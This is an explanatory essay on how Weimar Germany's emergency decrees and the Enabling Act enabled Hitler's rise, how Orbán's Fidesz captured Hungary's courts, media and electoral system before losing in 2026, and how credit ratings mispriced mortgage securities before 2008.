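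*Zerstörung oder Zusammenbruch* (Borowsky, 2005) describes how President Hindenburg's circle chose a replacement for Chancellor Müller's government before he resigned. In December 1929, General Kurt von Schleicher and Hindenburg's state secretary told Heinrich Brüning, who led the Catholic Centre Party's deputies, that Hindenburg would soon drop Müller. By January they were talking of an "anti-parliamentary" cabinet that could rely on Article 48 and on dissolving the Reichstag. Hindenburg refused to let Müller use the article and then offered it to Brüning, who took office within days of Müller's resignation.

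Brüning wanted to close the budget deficit with spending cuts and higher taxes. On 16 July 1930 the Reichstag rejected part of his bill by 256 votes to 193. The cabinet then put the whole bill into force as an emergency decree, the first time a government had done this with a bill that parliament had rejected. Most constitutional lawyers thought this unlawful. Two days later the deputies used their power to annul the decree, by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, so it could not annul the harsher version of the decree that he issued on 26 July.

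The election in September raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107. After that, it was mainly the threat of another dissolution that kept the Reichstag from repealing emergency decrees. *Crisis in Germany* (1930), in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, reported on 3 December that Hindenburg and Brüning were counting on the other parties' fear of the "Hitlerites" to save their new decree. Three days later the Social Democrats voted against repeal because, as Weimarer Republik's *December 1930* explains, seeking it could have led to a dissolution. The motions to repeal failed by 292 votes to 254. Borowsky adds that the party feared losing more voters and wanted to keep its coalition with the Centre in Prussia, the largest state. The register in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek, which goes up to May 1932, records many more motions to repeal decrees, but none that passed.

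The decrees meanwhile spread into ordinary government. They covered foreign films, a fee for travelling abroad, the beer tax and fertiliser for the spring sowing. One in March 1932 authorised the state's income and spending for the next three months, a power that parliaments usually insist on keeping. Another, in December 1931, cut wages by 9% and banned political uniforms, according to Weimarer Republik's *December 1931*. Schneider (1953) writes in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* that more and more decrees let the cabinet supplement or even alter the rules by itself.

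| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 42 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

Counts differ slightly, and another common figure for 1931 is 44 decrees. By any count, the Reichstag had lost most of its practical power by 1932. It kept all its legal powers, but the deputies who wanted to save the republic could not use the most important one without risking an election that would strengthen the republic's enemies.

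Franz von Papen, who replaced Brüning in June 1932, had hardly any support in the Reichstag. On 4 and 5 September his government issued two economic decrees. The second, according to Weimarer Republik's *September 1932*, let employers who took on more workers pay up to 20% less for part of the working week. On 12 September the deputies voted by 512 to 42 against the government and its decree of 4 September. Papen had already laid a dissolution order on the Speaker's desk, so he treated the vote as void. The order stated that Hindenburg was dissolving the Reichstag because it might repeal his decree.

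### Prussia, the fire decree and the Enabling Act

About three in five Germans lived in Prussia, which had its own large police force. Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, had led its government for most of the republic's existence, but only as a caretaker since his coalition lost its majority in April 1932. In June Papen lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force, and his decision contributed to the violence of the summer's election campaign. On 17 July a gun battle in Altona, near Hamburg, killed 18 people. Papen cited the disorder to claim that Prussia could not keep order, and on 20 July he used a decree under Article 48 to remove Braun's ministers and take control of the state and its police.

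Braun's party decided against a strike and went to court. On 25 October Germany's State Court let the takeover stand as a temporary measure but left Braun's ministers the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the state governments. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. So when he first visited the Reichsrat three days later, he met delegates of the government that Papen had removed. According to Schneider, he demanded a change at once. On 6 February Hindenburg signed another decree, which took away what the court had left to Braun.

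On the night of 27 February a fire gutted the Reichstag building. The Nazis called it the start of a Communist rising, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven of the rights that the article allowed a president to suspend, with no end date. The police could now hold people without charge, and they arrested thousands of Communists. The decree also let the national government take over any state that failed to restore order, and in early March Hitler used this to install commissioners in Bavaria, Saxony and the other states that his party did not yet control. Morsey calls the decree, which was never repealed, the real basic law of the Third Reich.

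Hitler still wanted an enabling act that would let his cabinet pass laws contrary to the constitution. The act had to meet the rule for constitutional amendments in Article 76. Two-thirds of all Reichstag members (432 of 647) had to be present, and two-thirds of those present had to vote in favour. The election of 5 March had given his coalition a little over half the seats.

Arrests under the fire decree had helped to keep all 81 Communist deputies away from this vote, though Article 48 had no formal part in it. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, worried that a boycott by the Social Democrats and even one small Catholic party would leave the Reichstag without a quorum. He had the Reichstag change its rules so that a deputy who was absent without an excuse counted as present. Only the Social Democrats objected. Schneider argues that the Reichstag gave up the constitution with this rule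 change, before it voted on the act.

On 23 March 1933 the act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats opposed. All but one of the Centre's 73 deputies voted for it. Brüning later recalled that Hitler had promised them a letter about restoring civil liberties, but the letter never arrived. By Schneider's figures, the act would still have passed by 372 votes to 166 if the Centre's 72 had voted no. The arrests mattered because 372 votes would have been 60 short in a full house. The Centre could have stopped the act lawfully by joining the Social Democrats in a boycott, but it had just helped to change the rule that would have made a boycott work.

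The Reichsrat raised no objection that evening, because Nazis or Hitler's commissioners now instructed all its members. The act contained limits, which reassured many of the conservatives who supported it.

| Limit in the act | What became of it |
|---|---|
| It would lapse if another government replaced the present one | The main conservative minister left in June 1933, and lawyers held that the government was the same as long as Hitler led it |
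| The Reichstag had to remain as an institution | In July 1933 the cabinet banned every party except the Nazis |
| The Reichsrat had to remain too | The cabinet ended the states' independence and abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934 |
| The president's rights were untouchable | Hitler merged the presidency with his own office when Hindenburg died in August 1934 |
| It would expire on 1 April 1937 | The Reichstag extended it in 1937 and 1939, and in 1943 Hitler extended it himself |

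Hitler had told the deputies that he would use the Enabling Act only for vital measures. His cabinet passed 218 laws under it by the end of 1933, while the Reichstag passed seven more during the entire regime. The requirement that the chancellor countersign presidential decrees had been a check on the president, but Hitler, as chancellor, could now withhold his signature to block any decree that Hindenburg might want to issue against him.

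### Why nobody stopped Hitler in 1933

At Hitler's first cabinet meeting, on 30 January, a conservative minister suggested suppressing the Communist Party. Hitler resisted because he feared a general strike. But six million people were out of work, so strikers could expect employers to replace them. The Social Democrats and the Communists also regarded each other as enemies. By the time the government moved against the Communists, the fire decree allowed it to arrest anyone who tried to organise a strike.

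The civil servants who had ignored Kapp obeyed Hitler, because the president had appointed him and the Reichstag had voted him his powers. Arnold Brecht, the Prussian official who had greeted Hitler in the Reichsrat, thought that judges and officials would probably have fought loyally against an open coup, and Schneider agrees. After 1923 Hitler had chosen his tactics with this in mind. In 1930 he swore before Germany's highest court that his party would use only constitutional means, and he later explained that a legal route avoided trouble with the army.

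Papen had taken control of Prussia's police in July 1932, and they came under the Nazi Hermann Göring when Hitler took office in January 1933. In February Göring enrolled some 50,000 men as auxiliary police, most of them from the SA and the SS. The takeover of Prussia had therefore removed one of the republic's strongest defences six months before Hitler became chancellor.

It was also hard to tell when to resist. Zerback writes in *Triumph der Gewalt* that many contemporaries saw Hitler's appointment as less of a break than it looks now. Conservatives outnumbered Nazis in his cabinet, and his government could pass for another that ruled by presidential decree. Resistance might well have failed anyway. The strikers of 1920 faced a few thousand rebels and an army that mostly stood aside, whereas strikers in 1933 would have faced the police, the SA and possibly the army.

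### Cause or instrument

Historians have long disagreed about whether the republic collapsed or was destroyed, and Borowsky sets out the two positions. Karl Dietrich Erdmann held that the coalition parties gave up parliamentary government in March 1930, when they could no longer put the state above the interests of their backers. Eberhard Kolb replied that, before the coalition fell, a group on the right had already set out to strip parliament of power and shut out the Social Democrats.

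The talks of December 1929 support Kolb's view. In the spring of 1930 the Reichstag still had a majority for the republic, but Hindenburg's circle preferred to govern without it. Ebert's record also supports his view, since Ebert held the same Article 48 powers during worse disorder and gave them back. Hitler's rise also depended on other articles of the constitution. Hindenburg appointed him chancellor under Article 53, and the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act under Article 76.

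The wording of Article 48 nevertheless made the plan much easier to carry out. Without it, Brüning would have had to bargain with the Social Democrats in July 1930 or resign. Instead he could threaten them, and they could let unpopular cuts take effect without voting for them. Each decree made compromise a little less necessary for everyone. The Reichstag Fire Decree did even more damage because it let Hitler suspend civil rights and seize the states with a single signature, before he had the votes to change the constitution. By then Article 48 had fully become a conduit for abuse, since the police were jailing people under a clause meant to keep the public safe.

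The Depression explains much of the Nazi vote, but not the plan to get rid of Müller, which came before the worst of the slump. The United States suffered a slump of similar depth and kept its constitution. By the summer of 1932 the parties were deadlocked, because Nazis and Communists together had won more than half the votes and no democratic majority was possible. The deadlock was much less severe in 1930, and the dissolution of the Reichstag that July made it worse. Papen lifted the ban on the SA, then used street violence as his excuse for taking over the Prussian government. The slump, the deadlock and the violence all made emergency rule look reasonable to people who were not hostile to democracy.

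Hitler became chancellor by appointment, having never won a majority in a free election. His party lost two million votes between July and November 1932. In January 1933 Schleicher, by then chancellor, asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag and delay the next election past the 60-day limit. Hindenburg refused to break the constitution, Schleicher resigned, and two days later Hindenburg lawfully appointed Hitler. The best reading is probably that a small group around the president had given up on the republic, and that Article 48, combined with the power to dissolve the Reichstag, let it act on that view without a coup. Borowsky adds that this group would have had no use for Hitler without his millions of voters.

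### How the Basic Law changed the design

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, broke up the combination of powers that Hindenburg had used. The president became largely ceremonial and can no longer rule by decree. The Bundestag, which replaced the Reichstag, elects the chancellor and can remove him only by electing a successor. Parties united only by opposition to a government, like those of the 236 deputies in July 1930, therefore can't bring it down. The president can dissolve the Bundestag only in a few situations, for instance when a chancellor loses a confidence vote and asks for an election.

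The Basic Law at first allowed only a narrow form of emergency legislation, for six months at most and with the consent of the Bundesrat, the states' chamber. No government has used it. Parliament added fuller emergency powers in 1968. Declaring a state of defence requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, which can end it at any time with the Bundesrat's agreement. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence.

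Article 79 of the Basic Law deals with the route that Hitler took in March 1933. Under the Weimar constitution, most leading lawyers believed that a two-thirds majority could change anything, including democracy. Carl Schmitt argued in 1928 that an amendment could not destroy the constitution's basic identity, but few colleagues agreed. Schmitt himself later defended Papen's takeover of Prussia in court and joined the Nazi Party. The Basic Law adopted the principle anyway, so no majority may abolish democracy, the division into states or the protection of human dignity.

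A two-thirds majority in both chambers can still change most of the rest of the Basic Law, and a simple majority can change much of what is set by ordinary law. Until December 2024, that included the number of judges on the Constitutional Court and the length of their terms. The main parties then moved those rules into the Basic Law, partly because of what elected governments in Hungary and Poland had done to their courts.

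## Hungary's courts, media and elections since 2010

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for sixteen years after his party, Fidesz, won the election of April 2010. He brought the courts, the election rules and most of the media under his party's control without deploying soldiers, making mass arrests or cancelling an election. By 2022 many political scientists no longer counted Hungary as a democracy. Voters still removed him in April 2026, and the next government began trying to repair the institutions he had captured.

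### A two-thirds majority and a new constitution

Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution. The parties that negotiated the end of communist rule in 1989 wrote an election law that gave the largest party far more seats than its share of the vote. Scheppele (2022), in *How Viktor Orbán Wins*, recalls that the Socialists won 54% of the seats in 1994 with 33% of the vote, and held 72% together with their liberal partners. To calm fears about how they might use this majority, the coalition added a clause to the constitution that required a four-fifths vote of parliament to replace it, although a two-thirds majority could still repeal the clause.

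In 2010 Fidesz won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. It amended the constitution twelve times in its first year, and one of the early amendments removed the four-fifths clause. It then drafted a new constitution in private, allowed nine days of debate and passed it with its own votes. The new text took effect in January 2012.

Until then, governments had usually needed some opposition votes to change the basic rules, which protected whoever had lost the last election. The new constitution protected Fidesz's choices from later governments. Only a two-thirds majority could change many of the new laws, and senior officials received terms of up to twelve years, while parliaments last four. The constitution also gave a three-member Fiscal Council a veto over the budget. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, calls this a trap door, because the president could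 dissolve parliament if it had no budget by 31 March. Officials appointed by Fidesz could therefore force a new election on a government that had beaten Fidesz.

### The judges

The Constitutional Court could strike down any law that breached the constitution, and any citizen could ask it to do so. A committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated its judges, so a government needed support from other parties. In 2010 Fidesz made the committee's membership proportional to each party's seats, which gave Fidesz control of the nominations. When the Court struck down a retroactive tax that autumn, parliament took away most of its power to review tax and budget laws.

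Parliament then raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, notes that parliament also gave individuals a new right to bring complaints about their own cases. This was likely to give the Court much more work, so critics could not easily tell whether the government was packing the Court or staffing it properly. By her account, the capture of the Court took three years. In 2013 parliament barred the Court from judging the content of constitutional amendments, so Fidesz could then write into the constitution whatever the Court had rejected as an ordinary law.

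From 2012, judges in Hungary's ordinary courts had to retire at 62 instead of 70. The most senior judges ran the courts, so the change opened up nearly half the presidencies of the lower courts, according to *Autocratic Legalism*. The Constitutional Court, which Fidesz did not yet fully control, struck the rule down in July 2012, and in November the European Union's Court of Justice held that it discriminated by age. The judges could return to work, but not to leading posts that others had taken, so the rulings did little for the independence of the courts.

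After András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court, criticised the judicial reforms, parliament cut his term short. Zsolt András Varga became head of the court, now called the Kúria, in 2021. He qualified only because parliament had amended several laws, and he could choose new judges and decide who heard each case. Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, was chief prosecutor from 2010 to 2025. Scheppele writes that he never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle. Parliament then made him president of the Constitutional Court.

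By the 2026 campaign the Constitutional Court was protecting the government's broadcasters. Political Capital (2026), in an election report written with five other Hungarian organisations, describes several rulings in which the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, found that public broadcasters had violated the equality of the parties. The Constitutional Court repeatedly annulled these rulings. One complaint, made on 8 March, led to a final judgment only on 13 April, the day after the vote. The capture of the courts was still incomplete, since some Kúria judges were willing to rule against the government's broadcasters even under the court's president, Varga.

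### The media

Newspapers and broadcasters with different owners had made it hard for any government to control what voters heard. In 2011 Fidesz set up a Media Council that it controlled and that could impose ruinous fines. According to *How Viktor Orbán Wins*, the government gained control of the media mainly through economic pressure. It stopped advertising in critical outlets and threatened the contracts of private companies that still advertised there. Friends of Orbán bought the weakened outlets cheaply, and the state resumed advertising in them. Newspapers were losing money all over the world at the time, so foreigners had no obvious reason to suspect the Hungarian government.

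In 2018, owners loyal to the government gave more than 500 media outlets to a single foundation. In 2022, the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television to present his programme. Hungarians' taxes were funding a broadcaster that withheld much of the information they needed to judge the government.

### How votes became seats

An election law protects voters by letting them dismiss a government. Fidesz rewrote Hungary's before the election of 2014. The new parliament had 199 seats instead of 386. As ODIHR's *Limited Election Observation Mission Final Report* on that election sets out, 106 members came from single-member constituencies and 93 from national party lists. (ODIHR is the election-monitoring office of the OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation.) Several other changes affected who won them:

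- A candidate no longer needed more than half the votes to avoid a second round. Whoever came first won, which hurt an opposition split among several parties.
- Surplus votes for winners now counted towards their party's list. Suppose candidate X gets 400 votes and candidate Y gets 200. Under the old system Y's 200 wasted votes went to Y's list. Under the new one X's list also receives 199, because X needed only 201 to win.
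- The government drew new constituencies in private. The smallest had about 60,000 voters and the largest about 90,000, and the large ones were mostly where the left was strong.
- Ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries could become citizens and vote by post. About 95% of them chose Fidesz in 2014. Hungarians who had emigrated had to vote in person at an embassy or consulate.

International observers initially took a milder view. ODIHR's *Needs Assessment Mission Report*, written before the 2014 vote, found that the new constituencies had largely corrected earlier inequalities in size. Both descriptions can be accurate, because constituencies may become more equal on average while the remaining differences all favour one party. By 2022 some constituencies deviated in size by up to 33%.

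Hungary's electoral system gave Fidesz more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in both 2010 and 2014. In 2010 the party won 263 of 386 seats, according to *Explaining Authoritarian Populist Behavior in Hungary*. In 2014 it won 133 of 199 with 44.54% of the vote, according to the near-final count in the Hungarian Government's *Prime Minister: Hungarian voters said no to hatred*.

| Year | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats | Seats ÷ votes |
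|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68.1% | 1.29 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.5% | 66.8% | 1.50 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 66.8% | 1.36 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 67.8% | 1.26 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 70.9% | 1.33 |

Between 2010 and 2014, Fidesz's vote share fell by more than eight points, but its seat share fell by just over one. The 133 seats it won in 2014, out of 199, were the minimum for the two-thirds majority it needed to keep amending the constitution. About 96 of them came from constituencies, 91% of which it won, and about 37 came from the lists. The constituencies therefore produced nearly all of the gap between its vote share and its seat share.

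Some of this would have happened under the old law too. According to XpatLoop's *OSCE Hungary Report Inaccurate Fundamental Rights Center Finds* (2014), a think tank that defended the new system calculated that the old one would have given the ruling parties 61% of the seats. Scheppele attributes six of Fidesz's 133 seats to winners' surplus votes, without which it would have had 127. On either calculation, Fidesz would have kept a comfortable majority but lost the power to change the constitution alone.

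The government kept changing the election rules as its opponents adapted. In 2020 it required every party with a national list to run candidates in at least 71 constituencies, up from 27, which made it harder for opposition parties to avoid running against each other. When six of them agreed on a joint list for 2022, a new law let people register to vote in constituencies where they did not live, and some 157,000 voters registered away from home that year. Nobody can tell how many seats these voters decided, because the election office counted their ballots together with those of Hungarians abroad.

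### Autocratic legalism

Scheppele, a sociologist at Princeton who has studied Hungary's constitution for decades, calls Orbán's method autocratic legalism. She took the phrase from Javier Corrales, who had used it to describe Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. In her version, an elected leader changes laws and the constitution to remove the checks on his own power. Each step follows the proper procedure, and the leader can usually name a respectable democracy with a similar rule. The damage comes from combining these rules without the other rules that make them safe elsewhere.

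*Autocratic Legalism* uses the drawing of constituencies as an example. American politicians draw them to suit their own party, but they do so separately in fifty states and must keep populations nearly equal. Germany lets a constituency's population be up to 15% above or below the average, but then uses party lists to make each party's share of seats match its national vote. A government that combines American map-drawing with German variation in size, and leaves out the safeguards of both, can win an election it ought to lose.

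Judges' terms work in a similar way. A twelve-year term normally protects a judge from politicians, but if one party has just chosen most of the judges, the same term protects that party after it loses office. A lawyer who examined only the term of office would find nothing wrong with it.

Legal changes are also hard to resist, as they were in Germany in 1933. Scheppele argues that people have learned to look for tanks, mass arrests and declared emergencies, and therefore overlook changes to the rules for appointing judges. Orbán's government did often rule by decree under declared states of danger from 2020, but it had already captured the courts by then.

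The theory's weak point is distinguishing an autocratic legalist from an ordinary reformer. Scheppele's main warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions that check a leader. But a government that replaces captured judges also attacks such institutions, so applying the sign requires judging how those institutions behaved beforehand. The theory also explains Orbán's two-thirds majorities better than his victories. He would probably have won in 2022 under almost any electoral rules, since Fidesz finished 20 points ahead of the united opposition. Scheppele herself credits the result to the party's handling of the war in Ukraine and its generous spending before the vote.

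### The election of April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz and its ally took 52 with 38.6% of the vote. Turnout was a record 79.6%. The result disproved Scheppele's 2022 claim that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the election rules.

The campaign was still unequal. Political Capital reports that outlets friendly to the government made up over 80% of the traditional media, that parliament abolished the cap on campaign spending in June 2025, and that the government sent party messages to email addresses it had collected for Covid-19 notices. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings* (2026) adds that only the president of the National Election Commission could propose decisions and that parties outside parliament had lost their votes on the commission.

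Political Capital gives economic failure as one of the main reasons for the defeat. From 2023 Hungary had the highest inflation in the European Union, growth had stalled, and hospitals and schools were getting worse. Magyar toured the country and reached villages where Fidesz had faced little competition. Most of the smaller opposition parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote. Because the electoral system rewards whoever comes first, Orbán's own rules then worked against him. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele 2026) also makes this point. The think tank that defended the law in 2014 had claimed that it "does not benefit a certain political group but the more popular force". The 2026 result supports this claim for the winner's bonus, but it doesn't excuse the way the constituencies were drawn or the unequal treatment of voters abroad.

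Orbán conceded defeat. Political Capital suspects that a narrower margin might have led to a different outcome, because Fidesz had spent the campaign alleging Ukrainian and EU interference and could have used those allegations to contest the result.

### Repair by supermajority

Orbán's appointees stayed in office. Magyar called on President Tamás Sulyok, the constitutional judges, the chief prosecutor and the heads of the Kúria and the Media Council to resign, but they made clear that they would not. Only five of the fifteen constitutional judges had terms ending within four years.

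On 13 July parliament passed a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent. Pro TV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* lists its contents:

- It ended Sulyok's term and let parliament choose a successor for up to five years.
- Constitutional judges again had to retire at 70, and the judges again chose their own president.
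- The Constitutional Court gained wider power over budget and tax matters.
- The Fiscal Council lost its veto.
- Judges could start proceedings to remove the head of the Kúria and the head of the office that runs the courts.
- Fewer laws would need a two-thirds majority.
- Nobody who had sat in parliament for twelve years, or won a seat at three elections, could stand again.

Most of these items undo something Fidesz did. The last one is harder to defend, because it bars many of the new government's most experienced opponents. Fidesz's parliamentary leader resigned over it, according to Dawn's *Hungary's parliament okays amendment to oust president*. Human Rights Watch said the changes resembled those of the Fidesz era, and Amnesty International insisted that Sulyok had a right to fair proceedings. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, called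 the removals "perilous but necessary".

The retirement age is the closest parallel with Orbán's methods, because both governments used a general age rule to remove particular judges. Magyar's government could reply that it had restored an old limit and let the judges choose the Court's president again. But parliament still filled the vacancies, and it did so quickly. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reports that critics compared the hurried election of the first new judge, Pál Sonnevend, on 27 July, to Orbán's way of working. Fidesz boycotted his hearing because it disputed that the seat was vacant, although one of its own politicians praised him, according to 444's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság elnöke, a testület iránti bizalom helyreállítását ígéri* (2026). Parliament elected five more judges in September. Portfolio's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság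 új elnöke* (2026) reports that on 2 November the judges elected Sonnevend, a long-standing critic of the 2010s constitution, as their president by secret ballot.

On 3 November parliament passed a law to protect state assets, 26 hours after receiving the bill. The new president, András Baka, apparently the same man who had lost his post at the Supreme Court in Orbán's first years, refused to sign it and sent it to the Constitutional Court. Vallach reports in *Maďarský Ústavný súd rozhodol o zákone o ochrane štátneho majetku* that on 3 December the Court struck down several provisions, partly because they unjustifiably restricted the rights of minority investors. Magyar complained that oligarchs were lobbying everywhere and promised to settle the matter within days.

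This is moderately good news for the repair of Hungary's institutions, since a president who owed his post to the new majority had challenged its law. The ruling is weaker evidence about the new judges, because they held only six of the court's fifteen seats and Orbán's appointees could have decided the case. Magyar's response will matter more, because Fidesz used to answer such rulings by amending the constitution and Tisza has the votes to do the same.

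Progress with the media is uneven. The new government suspended news programmes on public television and radio in July while it reorganised them. One of Orbán's allies offered to give it his media companies for nothing, according to Scheppele, but accepting them would replace one politically controlled press with another.

Almost all of this depended on the distortion in the election law. A proportional system would have given Tisza about 106 seats for its 53.2% of the vote, 27 short of what it needed to amend the constitution. Magyar would still have become prime minister, but the old president, the old Court and the Fiscal Council could have blocked him. Donald Tusk's coalition faced similar obstacles in Poland after it narrowly won the 2023 election, which followed eight years of rule by the Law and Justice party. The president was allied with that party and the Constitutional Tribunal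 was packed. In Scheppele's judgement, the coalition had made only modest gains after three years.

Hungary's voters could undo much of the capture because the flaw that had allowed it was still there, but that flaw also lets whoever wins the next two-thirds majority capture the same bodies again. ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary* ties lasting recovery to repairing the election law, the Constitutional Court and judicial checks. In the Kellogg Institute's *Democracy Paradox Podcast*, Scheppele proposes judging the new government by whether the country can hold another free election in which power can change hands. Legal reform cannot reverse some losses, such as the departure of more than half a million people after 2010.

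### Coups, elected incumbents and recoveries

Hungary's route has become common. Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), observed that open coups and crude election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on themselves one at a time, had become more common. By Milan Svolik's count, soldiers ended many of the democracies that failed during the Cold War, but elected incumbents have ended most of those that failed since. He attributes this to polarisation, arguing that voters who dislike the other side enough will forgive their own leader for bending the rules.

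Huq and Ginsburg (2018) call a sudden collapse of democracy reversion and a gradual one retrogression. They found that over the previous quarter-century the risk of reversion had declined while the risk of retrogression had risen sharply. They judged that constitutions offer weak protection against retrogression, and that much therefore depends on political leaders and popular resistance.

Researchers call it a "U-turn" when a country's democracy declines and soon afterwards improves. Scheppele cites a study of 102 attempted U-turns between 1900 and 2023, of which nearly 70% ended in democracy. Of the 39 countries whose democracies had broken down completely, 33 became democracies again. A second group of researchers followed the cases for longer and found that, in the last thirty years, 90% of the democracies that were captured and then made a U-turn went through another autocratic episode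 within five years.

These findings are compatible because the first study records where a turnaround led and the second records what happened afterwards. A new episode of decline can also stop well short of a breakdown. Both studies include only countries where a recovery had begun, so neither figure gives the chance that a captured democracy will recover at all. They suggest that Hungary's election was the easier part of its recovery. Scheppele's closest comparisons are Poland, Brazil and the United States, where Donald Trump lost in 2020 and returned to office four years later.

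### Whether the decline is real

Many of these numbers rest on expert opinion. V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of specialists to score countries on things like the independence of their courts. Its 2025 report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in over two decades that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Experts can disagree about the same country. The Economist Intelligence Unit still called Hungary a flawed democracy years after V-Dem had begun to class it as an electoral autocracy.

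Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), compared expert ratings of democracy with facts that need less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, by how much they win and whether leaders evade term limits. Worldwide, these indicators showed little decline over the previous decade. One explanation they offered is that experts began scoring countries more harshly after reading so much about backsliding. They did not deny that some countries had declined.

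Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that somebody still has to choose which facts to count, and that a leader who avoids obvious abuses will score well on those measures. They also tested whether their experts had grown more pessimistic and found little sign of it.

Hungary shows the weaknesses of both event counts and democracy ratings. Orbán's government relied on advertising budgets and appointment rules, so a count of jailed journalists or stolen ballot boxes would have missed nearly all of what it did. A count of defeated incumbents would eventually have detected the change, since Hungarians voted out every government but one between 1990 and 2010 and then re-elected Fidesz three times running. But that count would also have recorded a full recovery when Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026, even though his appointees still held the presidency, the Constitutional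 Court and the Media Council. The same election showed that Hungarians could still change their government by voting, which the ratings had led many people to doubt.

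## Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis

A credit rating is an expert opinion, but American regulators gave credit ratings legal force. In the years before 2008, the three main rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, gave their highest grade to huge quantities of securities made from risky home loans. Banks, insurers and pension funds bought them because of that grade. When the loans went bad, investors whom the rules were supposed to protect lost money.

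### How ratings became a legal test of safety

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to D, for a borrower in default. Bonds rated in the BBB range or better are called investment grade, and the rest are called junk. John Moody published the first such grades, for American railway bonds, in 1909. He sold them to investors, who wanted a warning about borrowers they had no time to study.

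Regulators began to use these grades in their rules in the 1930s. In 1936 American banking regulators barred banks from buying bonds below investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American securities markets, let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and it decided which agencies' ratings counted. Later rules confined money-market funds, where people keep spare cash, almost entirely to highly rated debt, and many pension funds set similar limits for themselves.

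The rules on bank capital mattered even more. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs a bank's losses first. International rules required banks to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of assets, after adjusting the assets for risk. A $100 home loan usually counted as $50, so the bank needed $4. Under an American rule of 2001, a $100 mortgage security with one of the top two grades counted as only $20, so the bank needed $1.60. A bank could therefore cut the capital it needed for home loans by 60% by swapping them for top-rated securities made from home loans. A 2% loss on those securities would exceed the capital held against them.

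Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in 1999 that the agencies had come to sell "regulatory licences" as well as information. A top rating let a borrower sell bonds to banks and funds that could not otherwise buy them, so it was worth paying for even if investors learned nothing from it. An agency could therefore keep its customers even if its judgement got worse.

### How pooling made risky loans look safe

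To make a mortgage security, a bank buys thousands of home loans, pools them and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides the claims into ranked slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses and pays the most interest, and the top tranche loses money only after the ones below it have lost everything. In a typical pool of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit), 80% to 95% of the value received a AAA rating.

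Suppose a pool holds five equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default. Holders of the lower tranche absorb the first two defaults, so the top security loses money only if at least three loans default. If the defaults are independent, like separate rolls of a die, the chance of this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or 0.86%. The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five defaults, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to pick which loans fail. Five loans that each fail one time in ten have yielded a security that fails less than one time in a hundred.

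Now suppose the five loans always default together. The security's risk is then 10%, the same as a single loan's, so pooling does not reduce the risk.

Real mortgages lie between these extremes because their borrowers share a housing market. Suppose there is a 90% chance that house prices hold up and each loan has a 5% chance of default, and a 10% chance that prices fall and each loan has a 55% chance of default. Each loan's overall risk is still 10%, but the security's risk is now 6.0%, seven times the figure from the first calculation. An analyst who checked the loans one at a time would find the default risk he expected and miss the increased risk to the security.

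The middle tranches of mortgage securities, with ratings such as BBB, were hard to sell. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, banks put many of these tranches into a new pool and sliced it again, calling the result a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. A banker at Credit Suisse told a conference that since nobody would buy the BBB tranches, "we created the investor". The agencies gave most of each CDO a AAA rating, reasoning that if one tranche in the pool went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

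In the five-loan example, a second round would combine five of the securities, each backed by its own five loans, into a new one that loses money only if at least three of the five do.

| How defaults are related | Risk of one loan | Risk of the security | Risk after repackaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.86% | 0.0006% |
| Shared housing market | 10% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

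The second round cuts the risk to about one in 160,000 if defaults are independent, but makes it slightly worse if they depend on a shared housing market. The agencies made the same kind of error by assuming too little correlation, although they used far more elaborate models than this and never assumed complete independence. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country, with no gains in one region to offset losses in another.

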